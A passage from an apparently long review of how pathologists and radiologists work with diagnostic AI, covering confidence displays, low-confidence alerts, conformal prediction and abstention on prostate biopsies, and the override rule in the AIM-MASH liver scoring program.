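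Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone would reduce the benefit of the algorithm's help but not eliminate it. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, however, can make that help harmful. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the algorithm's output. They kept that conclusion in their 2025 revision.

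The laryngeal results don't support such a division for pathology, because pathologists working with the model did better than either alone. The explanation still matters for the display, because even a perfectly calibrated percentage would show a pathologist only how often the model is right, not how far its evidence overlaps with their own. On the six carcinoma slides that the model got wrong, pathologists missed the carcinoma both with and without assistance in 14 readings, which suggests that the overlap can be large. The laryngeal score was a gap, so it did not give pathologists the probability they would need even to begin the calculation.

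Readers' confidence in their own judgement matters too. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed Agarwal's experiment using all 227 radiologists in the public dataset. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the algorithm and 90.61% with it. Radiologists with lower unassisted accuracy gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation closer.

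A plausible reason is that people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. However, Martin's result is an association, and it was not statistically significant under another common measure of calibration. Training pathologists to judge their own confidence better may therefore not improve their use of an algorithm.

### Experiments that changed the display

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each included at least 30 clinicians and appeared before May 2025. Only two examined the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, on electrocardiograms, showing it improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the certainty shown was high. In the other, on chest X-rays, explanations helped experts when the AI's advice was low-certainty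 but did not help non-experts.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to making the comparison missing from the laryngeal study. They showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images, first with only a suggested diagnosis and later with a probability for each of three diagnoses. The model was right 81% of the time. When its highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took about 50% longer to decide than when they saw no probability. Clinicians should be more cautious when the model is less certain, but seeing these probabilities did not make them significantly more accurate.

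Clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the displayed probability was 90% or more, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. The published table gives this fall as 1.5 percentage points, and gives a larger but non-significant fall of 8.7 points for low probabilities. These two figures were probably swapped. As printed, one estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the other, although both come from the same clinicians. Swapping them back makes the precision nearly identical, as it is for the paper's other outcomes. Displaying high confidence may therefore have reduced accuracy by nearly nine points.

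Even so, the display may not have caused it. All clinicians saw the plain suggestions first and the probabilities later, and the researchers did not assign high and low probabilities at random. Images with high probabilities may have differed in other ways, and some of the later images also had the tumour location marked.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), a smaller mammography experiment, also added information step by step. Four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions. Their average accuracy was 75.0% unassisted, 75.3% with a heatmap, and 77.8% with the heatmap, the model's prediction and its certainty. The published results don't separate the effect of showing the certainty from that of showing the prediction. In interviews, the radiologists reported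 that they revised their first answer when the model's certainty was 70% to 80% and the heatmap was plausible. Whether that rule is sensible depends on how often predictions with that certainty are correct.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to pathology, using blood cells. It describes a score that doesn't rely on class probabilities. The system tries to reconstruct the input image from the features it used for the prediction, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Such a score might respond to crushed or badly cut tissue when a gap between probabilities does not, though the researchers did not test it on tissue slides.

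Five medical experts saw nine blood cell images with the model's prediction and this uncertainty score. They agreed with the model 12 of the 30 times they saw a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues conclude that a score alone is not enough to prevent over-reliance. But this result is hard to interpret because they chose half of the wrong predictions to have low uncertainty. For those, an expert who trusted the score would have been more likely to agree with the error. The study also had no comparison group without the score.

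The researchers then showed which parts of the cell had made the prediction uncertain, such as a nucleus with an unusual shape. This tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Showing a doubtful feature gives experts something to inspect, which a percentage does not. However, the study included only five people and nine images, which is only enough to justify a larger experiment.

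### A pop-up alert for low confidence

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues gave participants a video tutorial and a written guide, but concluded that these were not enough for the less experienced ones. They propose making low-confidence predictions easier to notice, for example with a pop-up alert, but did not test one.

Going by the study's figures, such an alert would at best have saved the five carcinoma diagnoses that pathologists made unassisted and then lost after seeing a wrong prediction. In the other 14 readings with a wrong prediction, the pathologist had already missed the carcinoma when working unassisted, so a reminder to look again would probably have done little. An alert that led to a new section of tissue or a colleague's opinion might have done more.

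An alert for high-confidence predictions could have prevented more errors. If the software had prompted pathologists to reconsider whenever they overrode a high-confidence prediction of carcinoma, it would have interrupted 12 wrong overrides. But it would also put pressure on pathologists who are right to override the model. The researchers describe three slides of high-grade dysplasia that the model classified as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. The model's published specificity implies six such false positives rather than three, so this alert may have had more chances to do harm.

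The lung trial raises another difficulty. Guo and colleagues divided their cases into three groups by the model's highest class probability. All of the model's errors fell in the lowest group, but it was still right in 93.8% of those cases. Alerts on the whole group would have cast doubt on about 15 correct predictions for each wrong one. Assistance also helped most in that group, raising pathologists' accuracy from 77.0% to 87.0%, compared with gains of 7.5 points in the other two. Making pathologists more suspicious of these predictions could easily have caused more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

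The threshold for "low confidence" therefore has to depend on how often the predictions below it are wrong and how well pathologists diagnose the same slides without those predictions. A laboratory would have to check the threshold on its own slides, since a different scanner or stain can change both the model's errors and its confidence scores.

Some alternatives to an alert are gentler and others are stricter. Some programs use coloured levels of suspicion instead of a number. The prototype Impetus, described in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020), does less automatically when its confidence is low. It counts its confidence as high when a slide has more than 200 positive image patches and more than twice as many positive patches as uncertain ones. The strictest option is to withhold doubtful predictions, which prevents pathologists from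 following those that are wrong but also from benefiting from those that are right.

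## Prostate biopsies: withholding uncertain predictions

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested abstention on prostate biopsies with a method that lets the user choose how often the algorithm may be wrong. The algorithm made 14 errors on 794 slides when it had to answer every time, but only one when it could abstain, which left 175 slides for a pathologist to diagnose without a suggestion. The experiment measured only the algorithm, so it could not show how well pathologists would diagnose those slides.

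### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction can be added to any trained algorithm that gives a probability for each label. It needs a set of calibration cases, which are slides with known diagnoses that the algorithm did not learn from. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, describe a simple version with three steps:

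1. Give each calibration slide a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly the algorithm's output fits the correct label. The score is 1 minus the probability the algorithm gave to that label.
2. Choose a tolerated error rate, α, and sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new slide, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold. The labels kept form the prediction set.

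Suppose nine calibration slides have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. For a tolerated error rate of 20%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.40, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.60. For 10%, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.70, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.30.

| Probabilities for a new slide | Prediction set, 20% errors tolerated | Prediction set, 10% errors tolerated |
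|---|---|---|
| Cancer 0.95, benign 0.05 | Cancer | Cancer |
| Cancer 0.65, benign 0.35 | Cancer | Cancer or benign |
| Cancer 0.55, benign 0.45 | Empty | Cancer or benign |

If a set contains one label, that label is the algorithm's prediction. A set with both labels means the algorithm can't rule out either at the chosen error rate, so it abstains. An empty set means no label fits well enough. Olsson and colleagues interpret this as a sign of unfamiliar tissue, but in the example it comes from a nearly even split between two labels.

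If the user tolerates only 5% errors, the position is 10, but there is no tenth score. The algorithm must then keep both labels on every slide, which is never wrong but useless. A stricter error rate therefore needs more calibration slides.

### What the guarantee covers

If the new slide comes from the same source as the nine calibration slides, its correct label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. The chance that it ranks above the eighth calibration score is therefore 2 in 10. In general, the probability that the set leaves out the correct label is at most α, averaged over new slides and over the calibration slides that could have been drawn. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor algorithm produces more sets with several labels.

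The guarantee applies to patients overall, not to each patient. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that prediction sets for skin images met their overall target, but that when the image showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, the sets left it out more often than the target allowed. Better-than-required results on common moles offset these errors. Olsson and colleagues reduced this problem by setting separate thresholds for benign and cancerous slides, so that the guarantee applied to each group.

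The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the slides that get a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that, in a two-label task, an algorithm could meet a 90% guarantee by giving both labels on 90% of slides and a single wrong label on the other 10%, so that every definite answer was wrong. They name the prostate experiment among those that misuse conformal prediction to select accurate answers, and recommend methods that directly control the accuracy of the selected answers. Their objection is correct in principle but made little difference on Olsson's ordinary slides, where the algorithm gave a single answer 78% of the time and was almost always right.

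A more practical problem is that there were too few calibration slides. Olsson and colleagues set the tolerated error rate at 0.1%, which under the standard formula requires at least 999 calibration slides in each group. They had 471 benign slides and 366 with cancer. They seem to have used a slightly looser rule, which excludes a label when no more than 0.1% of that label's calibration slides fit it worse than the new slide does. With so few slides, the rule excludes a label only when none of them fit it worse. The chance of wrongly excluding cancer is then up to 1 in 367, or 0.27%, and the chance of wrongly excluding benign is up to 1 in 472, or 0.21%. These error rates are still low, but they are more than twice the tolerated rate.

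### Results on ordinary slides and unusual tissue

The slides came from a Stockholm screening trial of men aged 50 to 69, run from 2012 to 2015. Olsson and colleagues used 6,951 slides to train the algorithm and 837 to calibrate it. They tested it on 794 slides from other men in the same trial, prepared in the same laboratory and scanned on the same machines. One experienced pathologist, Lars Egevad, set the reference standard. The team also collected 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, including rare cancers and benign changes that look like cancer.

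| | Ordinary slides, always answers | Ordinary slides, may abstain | Unusual tissue, always answers | Unusual tissue, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 618 | 135 | 33 |
| Wrong | 14 | 1 | 44 | 3 |
| Passed to the pathologist | 0 | 175 | 0 | 143 |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 1.8% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 8.3% |

On ordinary slides, the 14 errors included ten missed cancers, and only one error remained when the algorithm was allowed to abstain. The paper compares the resulting error rate of 0.1% with a reported 2% for pathologists. The comparison is uneven because the pathologists had to diagnose every slide, while the algorithm could skip the hardest 22%.

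The algorithm was much less useful on unusual tissue, although abstaining there was usually the right response. It abstained on 106 of the 108 benign lookalikes and called the other two cancer. It gave only 36 definite answers on unusual tissue, and one in 12 of them was wrong, compared with one in 619 on ordinary slides. The error rate is imprecise because there were so few answers, but it shows that the algorithm could give definite, wrong answers on tissue it had rarely or never seen.

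Grading was harder. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 (most aggressive) and often disagree about the middle grades. The algorithm gave the wrong grade to 117 of the 354 cancers when it had to choose one. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, its prediction set left out the correct grade in 62 cases and was empty in seven. It gave the correct grade alone in 132 cases and several grades, including the correct one, in 153. If all 62 errors were single grades, only 68% of its single grades were right, even though the setting was called 80% confidence.

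A set of two neighbouring grades may still represent the uncertainty better than one grade. Olsson and colleagues compared the sets with the votes of 23 specialists on 87 biopsies, and at the 80% setting the sets included 83% of the individual votes. Hagos and colleagues found a poorer match on 438 small images from cervical smears, labelled by four experts. The sets often included labels that no expert had chosen or left out labels that some had. Newer methods can at least make the sets smaller. On a public collection of prostate images, *LATA* (2026) reduced the share of three-label sets for the middle grades from about 12–14% to 8–9%.

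### Other scanners and laboratories

The guarantee assumes that the calibration slides represent the new ones, which is no longer true when the scanner changes. Olsson and colleagues trained the algorithm on images from one scanner, then tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both that scanner and another. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit on the first scanner but exceeded it at every setting on the second. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

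The failure is easy to detect. A statistical test needed about 49 slides to detect a change of scanner, and 10 to 12 to detect a change of both laboratory and scanner. But a laboratory has to run the test, because otherwise the algorithm may keep giving confident wrong answers. The remedy is to recalibrate on local slides. When Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 image patches from hospitals new to their lymph node algorithm, the guarantee held again. A laboratory that wants a 0.1% error rate would need 999 benign and 999 cancerous slides under the standard formula.

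Prostate algorithms have since become more robust. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model from some of the same researchers on 10,366 biopsy cores from 14 Swedish regions. The cores dated from 1998 to 2015, and the model's agreement with the reference pathologist on grade varied little with their age. The model gave a prediction for every core. It missed 150 of 4,133 cancerous cores and called 481 of 6,233 benign cores cancer, which left many errors that withholding uncertain predictions might prevent.

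The model also overestimated the probability of cancer. Conformal prediction can allow for this bias if the model has the same bias on the calibration slides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compared methods on eye disease screening, found that conformal prediction brought the share of prediction sets containing the right label close to its target, even when a model's probabilities were very inaccurate. According to the paper, meeting the target does not make the prediction for an individual patient reliable.

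An algorithm may also be given slides it wasn't built to classify. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system built around models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. On lung slides, with a 5% error rate, abstaining on about 15 patients reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four. But when the researchers mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, only 47.8% of the prediction sets contained the right label, instead of 95%, because neither lung cancer label could be right for the added patients.

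TRUECAM therefore screens out unfamiliar slides before it makes a prediction. A filter strict enough to catch 99% of them also rejected 39% of the genuine lung slides. A less strict filter, combined with larger prediction sets to allow for the slides it missed, kept the share close to 95%. This protection leads to more abstentions, and so to more work for pathologists.

### When withholding helps the pair

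Abstention saves the most work when the pathologist reads only the slides on which the algorithm abstains. In Olsson's test, the pathologist would read 175 slides instead of 794, and one error would go unread, compared with 14 if the algorithm never abstained. The saving would be smaller in practice because a man usually has several biopsies. The 794 slides came from 123 men, so even if the algorithm abstained on only 22% of slides, most men could still have at least one for the pathologist to read.

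If the pathologist reads every slide anyway, withholding predictions may do more harm than good. Assuming the algorithm's definite answers were the same as when it could not withhold any, 162 of the 175 withheld predictions were right and 13 were wrong. Withholding them would improve diagnosis only if a wrong prediction lowered pathologists' accuracy by more than about 12 times as much as a right one raised it. In the liver experiment, the loss was about four times the gain. That experiment involved a different task, and its ratio covers all slides rather than just the uncertain ones, but it suggests that the algorithm was right too often on the withheld slides for withholding to help.

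The balance would be better if most withheld predictions were wrong. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues reported five errors in which laryngeal pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis after a low-confidence prediction, and withholding those predictions could have prevented the errors. But this would not help with errors the algorithm makes confidently. Across four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the prediction set included the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong, and omitted it in the rest.

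The pathologist's accuracy on the withheld slides matters just as much. Olsson and colleagues illustrated a combined system by assuming that pathologists would diagnose these slides with expert accuracy. Its area under the curve was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the algorithm alone, but no pathologist took part in that test. In *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification*, Wang, Chen and colleagues report a similar result for a system that sends doubtful lymph nodes for mandatory review. It flagged every cancer the algorithm had missed and reduced the review of negative nodes by 73.2%. The researchers call this 100% "conditional" sensitivity, presumably because the pathologist still has to find the cancer in the flagged node.

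Slides that are hard for an algorithm are sometimes easy for people. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, an algorithm missed three high-grade cancers that were obvious to the pathologists who re-examined them. Passing slides like these to pathologists would work very well. But many of the unusual biopsies in Olsson's test are also difficult for pathologists, who might need an antibody stain or a colleague's opinion, not just a slide with no suggestion.

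### How people respond to an abstention

Simulations usually assume that people who receive no prediction decide as they would without an algorithm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians, who treated simulated patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or the message "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful ones. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few right ones to imitate an imperfect system.

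| Decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily. Clinicians with previous experience of decision support missed only slightly more treatments than they did without AI, but that comparison was exploratory, and these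 clinicians differed from the others in age and training.

This was a favourable test of withholding predictions, because about 89% of those withheld were wrong, compared with perhaps 7% in Olsson's ordinary test. The result may not apply to a single slide with one diagnosis. It could be more relevant to a set of prostate biopsies from one man, where a pathologist might see a prediction of "cancer" on two slides and no prediction on a third, and take the third to be benign.

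The wording of the message can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judging wildlife conservation images that an AI system had passed on to them were significantly more accurate when the researchers told them that the system had deferred but did not show its prediction. Pathology software could instead show the whole prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that such sets made people more accurate on tasks outside medicine than fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how people should best use a set. When the only labels are benign and cancer, a set with both gives the pathologist no more information than a message that the algorithm is unsure.

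Pathologists might also trust the remaining answers more once the algorithm withholds the doubtful ones. That trust would be justified on ordinary slides, where 618 of the 619 definite answers in Olsson's test were correct. But a pathologist who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may not look closely when the algorithm confidently calls an unusual benign gland cancer. No published study appears to have measured this effect with pathologists. Jabbour's analysis did not measure it either, because it covered the predictions that the system withheld rather than those it still showed. The Digital Pathology Association's *Conformal predictions address diagnostic ambiguity to improve dermatopathology lesion classification* (2026), a conference abstract on a tool for skin biopsies, calls for real-world use to find out how prediction sets affect pathologists' work.

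A reader study could measure how withholding uncertain predictions affects pathologists' trust in the rest. Pathologists would read the same slides unassisted, with every prediction shown, and with the uncertain ones withheld. The important slides would be those with a confident but wrong prediction, which would be shown in both assisted conditions. If pathologists accepted more of these errors when the uncertain predictions were withheld, withholding them would have made the pathologists too trusting. Such errors are rare on ordinary slides, so the researchers would have to include a lot of unusual tissue without letting the pathologists notice how much there was.

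## Fatty liver disease: accepting or rejecting the algorithm's score

AIM-MASH, a program from the company PathAI for scoring liver biopsies in drug trials, scores every usable image, whereas the prostate algorithm could return no answer. A pathologist then accepts or rejects the score. Pathologists who used AIM-MASH agreed with an expert panel more closely than those who worked alone. However, they could change a score only if they disagreed with it by at least two points. They very rarely did, so their results were almost identical to the algorithm's.

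The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a progressive form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. It was called NASH until 2023, and regulators still call the program AIM-NASH.

### Four scores and a drug's effect

Pathologists score four features of each biopsy.

| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat droplets in liver cells | 0–3 |
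| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0–3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, rounded liver cells | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis | Scar tissue, with 4 meaning cirrhosis | 0–4 |

Ballooning is the hardest feature for pathologists to agree on. According to Onoiu, Parada Domínguez and Joven (2025), in *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies*, the scoring system doesn't define a ballooned cell and grades severity only as "few" or "many". In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025) showed three liver pathologists 160 small areas of tissue. At least one of them saw ballooning in 118 areas, but all three saw it in only 65.

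Trials use these scores to choose patients and to judge whether the drug worked. To enrol, a patient commonly needs a total of at least 4 for the first three features, with at least 1 for each. A second biopsy after treatment shows "MASH resolution" if ballooning is 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1. Another common goal is for fibrosis to fall by at least one stage. A one-point difference between pathologists can therefore decide whether a patient counts as having responded.

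Such errors can hide a real effect even if they are equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Suppose a drug resolves MASH in 30% of patients and a placebo in 10%. The pathologist recognises 80% of the true resolutions and wrongly reports resolution in 15% of the other patients. The trial would record response rates of 34.5% and 21.5%, a difference of 13 percentage points instead of 20. The trial would need about three times as many patients to detect this smaller difference as reliably.

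More consistent scoring could recover some of this lost effect, but the evidence from finished trials is mixed. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to rescore biopsies from a trial in which no treatment had met the main goal. Among patients on a combination of two drugs, the algorithm found MASH resolution in 24%, while the trial's pathologist found it in 5%. But the difference from placebo was not statistically significant with either method.

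The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes other reanalyses. In a trial of pegbelfermin, only the algorithm's scores showed a significant benefit. In a trial of resmetirom, which regulators have since approved, the algorithm's scores showed a smaller difference in one measure of improvement than the main pathologist's scores (22 points against 30). No pathologist reviewed the algorithm's scores in these reanalyses. A larger measured effect would not prove that the scores were more accurate, because nobody knows the drug's true effect.

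### What the pathologist can change

Pulaski and colleagues and the European Medicines Agency describe the same basic procedure:

1. A laboratory scans two slides from each biopsy, one with the routine stain and one with a stain for scar tissue. The algorithm scores all four features.
2. The pathologist checks that the tissue, stain and scan are good enough, and looks for signs of other diseases.
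3. The pathologist reviews the algorithm's scores next to the slide images, and can switch on coloured overlays that show where the algorithm found each feature.
4. If the pathologist's own judgement is within one point of a score, the algorithm's score becomes final. In the validation study, pathologists could record a one-point disagreement, but this did not change the score.
5. If the pathologist disagrees by two points or more, a second pathologist reviews that feature independently. If the second agrees with the first, their score is final. Otherwise they discuss the case, and if they still disagree, the first pathologist's score stands.

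The pathologist doesn't have to record a score before seeing the algorithm's, so anchoring is possible, as it was with tumour cell percentages.

The two-point rule also restricts overriding more than it may appear to. Ballooning is scored 0, 1 or 2, so a pathologist cannot change the algorithm's 1 to a 0, even when certain that the biopsy contains no ballooned cells. That change could decide whether the patient's MASH has resolved. Similarly, the pathologist can change a fibrosis stage of 2 only to 0 or 4, although trials count a one-stage change as a response.

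Pulaski and colleagues chose the rule to stop pathologists from bringing their individual differences back into the scores. This makes sense in a trial, which compares groups of patients. If the algorithm scores ballooning slightly too high in everyone, the comparison may suffer less than if the scores depend on who read the slide. But this argument fails if a drug changes the tissue in a way the algorithm misreads, because the error would then affect mainly the treated group. The researchers acknowledge that drugs with new mechanisms could challenge the algorithm. They rely on the pathologist's review to catch such problems, but under the two-point rule that review can correct only large errors.

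### The validation study

Pulaski and colleagues validated the program on more than 1,400 biopsies from four completed trials. PathAI and four drug companies funded the work, and many of the researchers worked for PathAI. According to the European Medicines Agency, the biopsies for the assisted readings came from three of the four trials.

Eight liver pathologists scored the biopsies unassisted, with at least three reading each one. Six pathologists provided the assisted scores, one per biopsy. The reference standard was a consensus of other experts. Two scored each biopsy separately, and a third, who did not know their scores, settled disagreements. If the third score matched neither of the first two, all three experts discussed the case.

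The researchers measured agreement with this consensus by linearly weighted kappa, as in the laryngeal study. They considered assisted reading superior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa was above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval was above −0.1, a margin they had set in advance. Non-inferiority is the weaker finding because it allows assisted reading to be slightly worse.

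| Feature | Algorithm alone | Assisted | Unassisted | Assisted minus unassisted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

Assisted reading was superior for inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most, and non-inferior for steatosis and fibrosis. It was also better at identifying MASH resolution (kappa 0.54 versus 0.37). These gains are substantial for a trial that would otherwise rely on one pathologist.

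Many trials already use a panel of pathologists, which is a harder standard to match than a single reader. When Pulaski and colleagues compared one assisted pathologist with the median score of at least three unassisted ones, assisted reading was non-inferior for every feature, but its kappa was lower for steatosis (0.68 against 0.75) and fibrosis (0.65 against 0.72). A drug company would benefit by getting roughly comparable scores from one pathologist instead of three.

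Trials often enrol patients with fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. Compared with unassisted pathologists, assisted pathologists correctly identified a larger share of these patients (by 9.3 percentage points) but correctly excluded a smaller share of the others (by 8.6 points). A trial that used the program would therefore miss fewer eligible patients but admit more ineligible ones.

Most of the assisted and unassisted scores came from different pathologists, so some of the gain could be due to differences between the two groups. This probably matters little, because the assisted scores were so close to the algorithm's. In a subset of biopsies that the same pathologist had read with and without assistance, agreement on inflammation was again clearly higher with it.

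### How often pathologists rejected a score

Pathologists disagreed with the algorithm by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. They disagreed by two points, enough to reject the score, in 0.27% of cases for steatosis (roughly four scores) and 1.83% for fibrosis (roughly 26 scores). The rates for the other two features were in between.

Neither Pulaski and colleagues nor the European Medicines Agency reports whether those rejections brought the scores closer to the consensus. Comparing the algorithm alone with assisted reading answers this only indirectly. For three features, kappa rose by 0.003 or less, so the rejections can have made little difference either way.

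For fibrosis, kappa was 0.017 higher for pathologists assisted by the algorithm than for the algorithm alone. By a rough calculation, 26 rejections could produce a gain of that size if most of them moved the stage towards the consensus. But the assisted figure covers 23 fewer biopsies. If pathologists had set these aside as unreadable, and the algorithm had scored them badly, excluding them would also have raised kappa. That would still be a useful contribution, but it would come from pathologists checking slide quality rather than correcting scores.

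### The four outcomes of an override decision

Each decision to accept or reject a score has one of four outcomes.

| | Algorithm's score is right | Algorithm's score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathologist accepts** | The right score stands | The error stands |
| **Pathologist rejects** | A right score is lost | The pathologist may correct the error |

Rejecting a wrong score helps only if the replacement is better. If the consensus score is 2 and the pathologist changes the algorithm's 1 to a 3, the new score is just as far off. Rejecting a correct score does harm unless a later check restores it, as the second pathologist may do in the AIM-MASH procedure. The laryngeal pathologists made this mistake when they overrode correct predictions of carcinoma.

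Pathologists working with the algorithm are therefore more accurate than the algorithm alone only if they correct wrong scores more often than they reject right ones. The override rate, the share of all scores that pathologists reject, does not show whether they do. In the following invented example, an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 scores, and two groups of pathologists each reject 100 scores, or 10%.

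| Per 1,000 scores | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted | 840 | 880 |
| Right scores rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong scores accepted | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong scores rejected and corrected | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong scores rejected but still wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 87% | 94% |

The algorithm alone is 90% accurate, so group A makes the results worse and group B makes them better. Group A's readers reject 40% of the wrong scores and fewer than 7% of the right ones, so they are six times as likely to reject a score if it is wrong. But there are nine times as many right scores as wrong ones, so their mistaken rejections outnumber their corrections.

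Both groups corrected three quarters of the wrong scores they rejected. At that rate, at least 58 of a group's 100 rejections would have to be of wrong scores for pathologists using the algorithm to be more accurate than the algorithm alone. In Group A only 40 were, so its assisted readings were less accurate than the algorithm. If Group A's pathologists were 80% accurate unassisted, a study that compared only assisted and unassisted reading would still report a gain in accuracy of seven percentage points.

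This arithmetic also gives some support to the two-point rule. Unassisted pathologists agreed with the consensus less closely than the algorithm did on inflammation and ballooning, so letting them change any score could easily have made those scores worse. But pathologists who override selectively might do much better than their unassisted average suggests, because they would change only the scores they felt sure about.

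### Why a low rejection rate is hard to interpret

Suppose two hospitals each reject 1% of an algorithm's scores. In the first, the algorithm is right 99% of the time and careful pathologists catch the errors. In the second, it is right 85% of the time and the pathologists accept nearly everything without looking closely. Despite the same rejection rate, at least 14 of every 100 final scores are wrong at the second hospital, whereas the first had only 1 error per 100 even before its pathologists reviewed the scores.

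The two-point rule is another reason pathologists rejected so few AIM-MASH scores. The European Medicines Agency reports that AIM-NASH agreed with the consensus on fibrosis 63.5% of the time, so more than a third of its stages differed from the consensus, but pathologists rejected fewer than 2%. Most of the differences were probably of one stage, which pathologists could not change under the rule.

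Not all of these differences were the algorithm's errors, because the consensus is uncertain. When two separate groups of pathologists scored inflammation, the kappa between their median scores was only 0.44.

One-point disagreements with the algorithm were also fewer than one might expect from how often pathologists disagree with each other. When two pathologists scored the same biopsy unassisted, their scores differed in 44% of cases for ballooning and 55% for inflammation. Pathologists who could see the algorithm's score differed from it by one point in at most 22% of cases. The algorithm's score may simply be closer than a second pathologist's to what a typical pathologist would give. But anchoring could also explain the drop, and busy pathologists had little reason to record a one-point disagreement because doing so did not change the score.

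The rule also affects the results on consistency. On 79 biopsies that several pathologists scored with the program, they agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.91 and 1. Without the program, kappas for pairs of pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.74. Consistent scores are valuable in a trial, but the high kappas don't mean that the pathologists judged the tissue the same way. Under the rule, two pathologists who each disagree with the algorithm by one point, in opposite directions, still end up with the same final score.

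Researchers could find out more in three ways:

- They could insert a few scores that are wrong by two points and count how many the pathologists reject. The errors would have to be rare, or pathologists would become unusually suspicious.
- They could have pathologists score some biopsies before seeing the algorithm's scores, which would show how far the display shifts their judgement.
- They could compare the recorded one-point disagreements with the consensus. The validation study has roughly 220 to 320 of these for each feature, far more than the number of rejections, so they would be a much better test of whether pathologists' objections are usually right.

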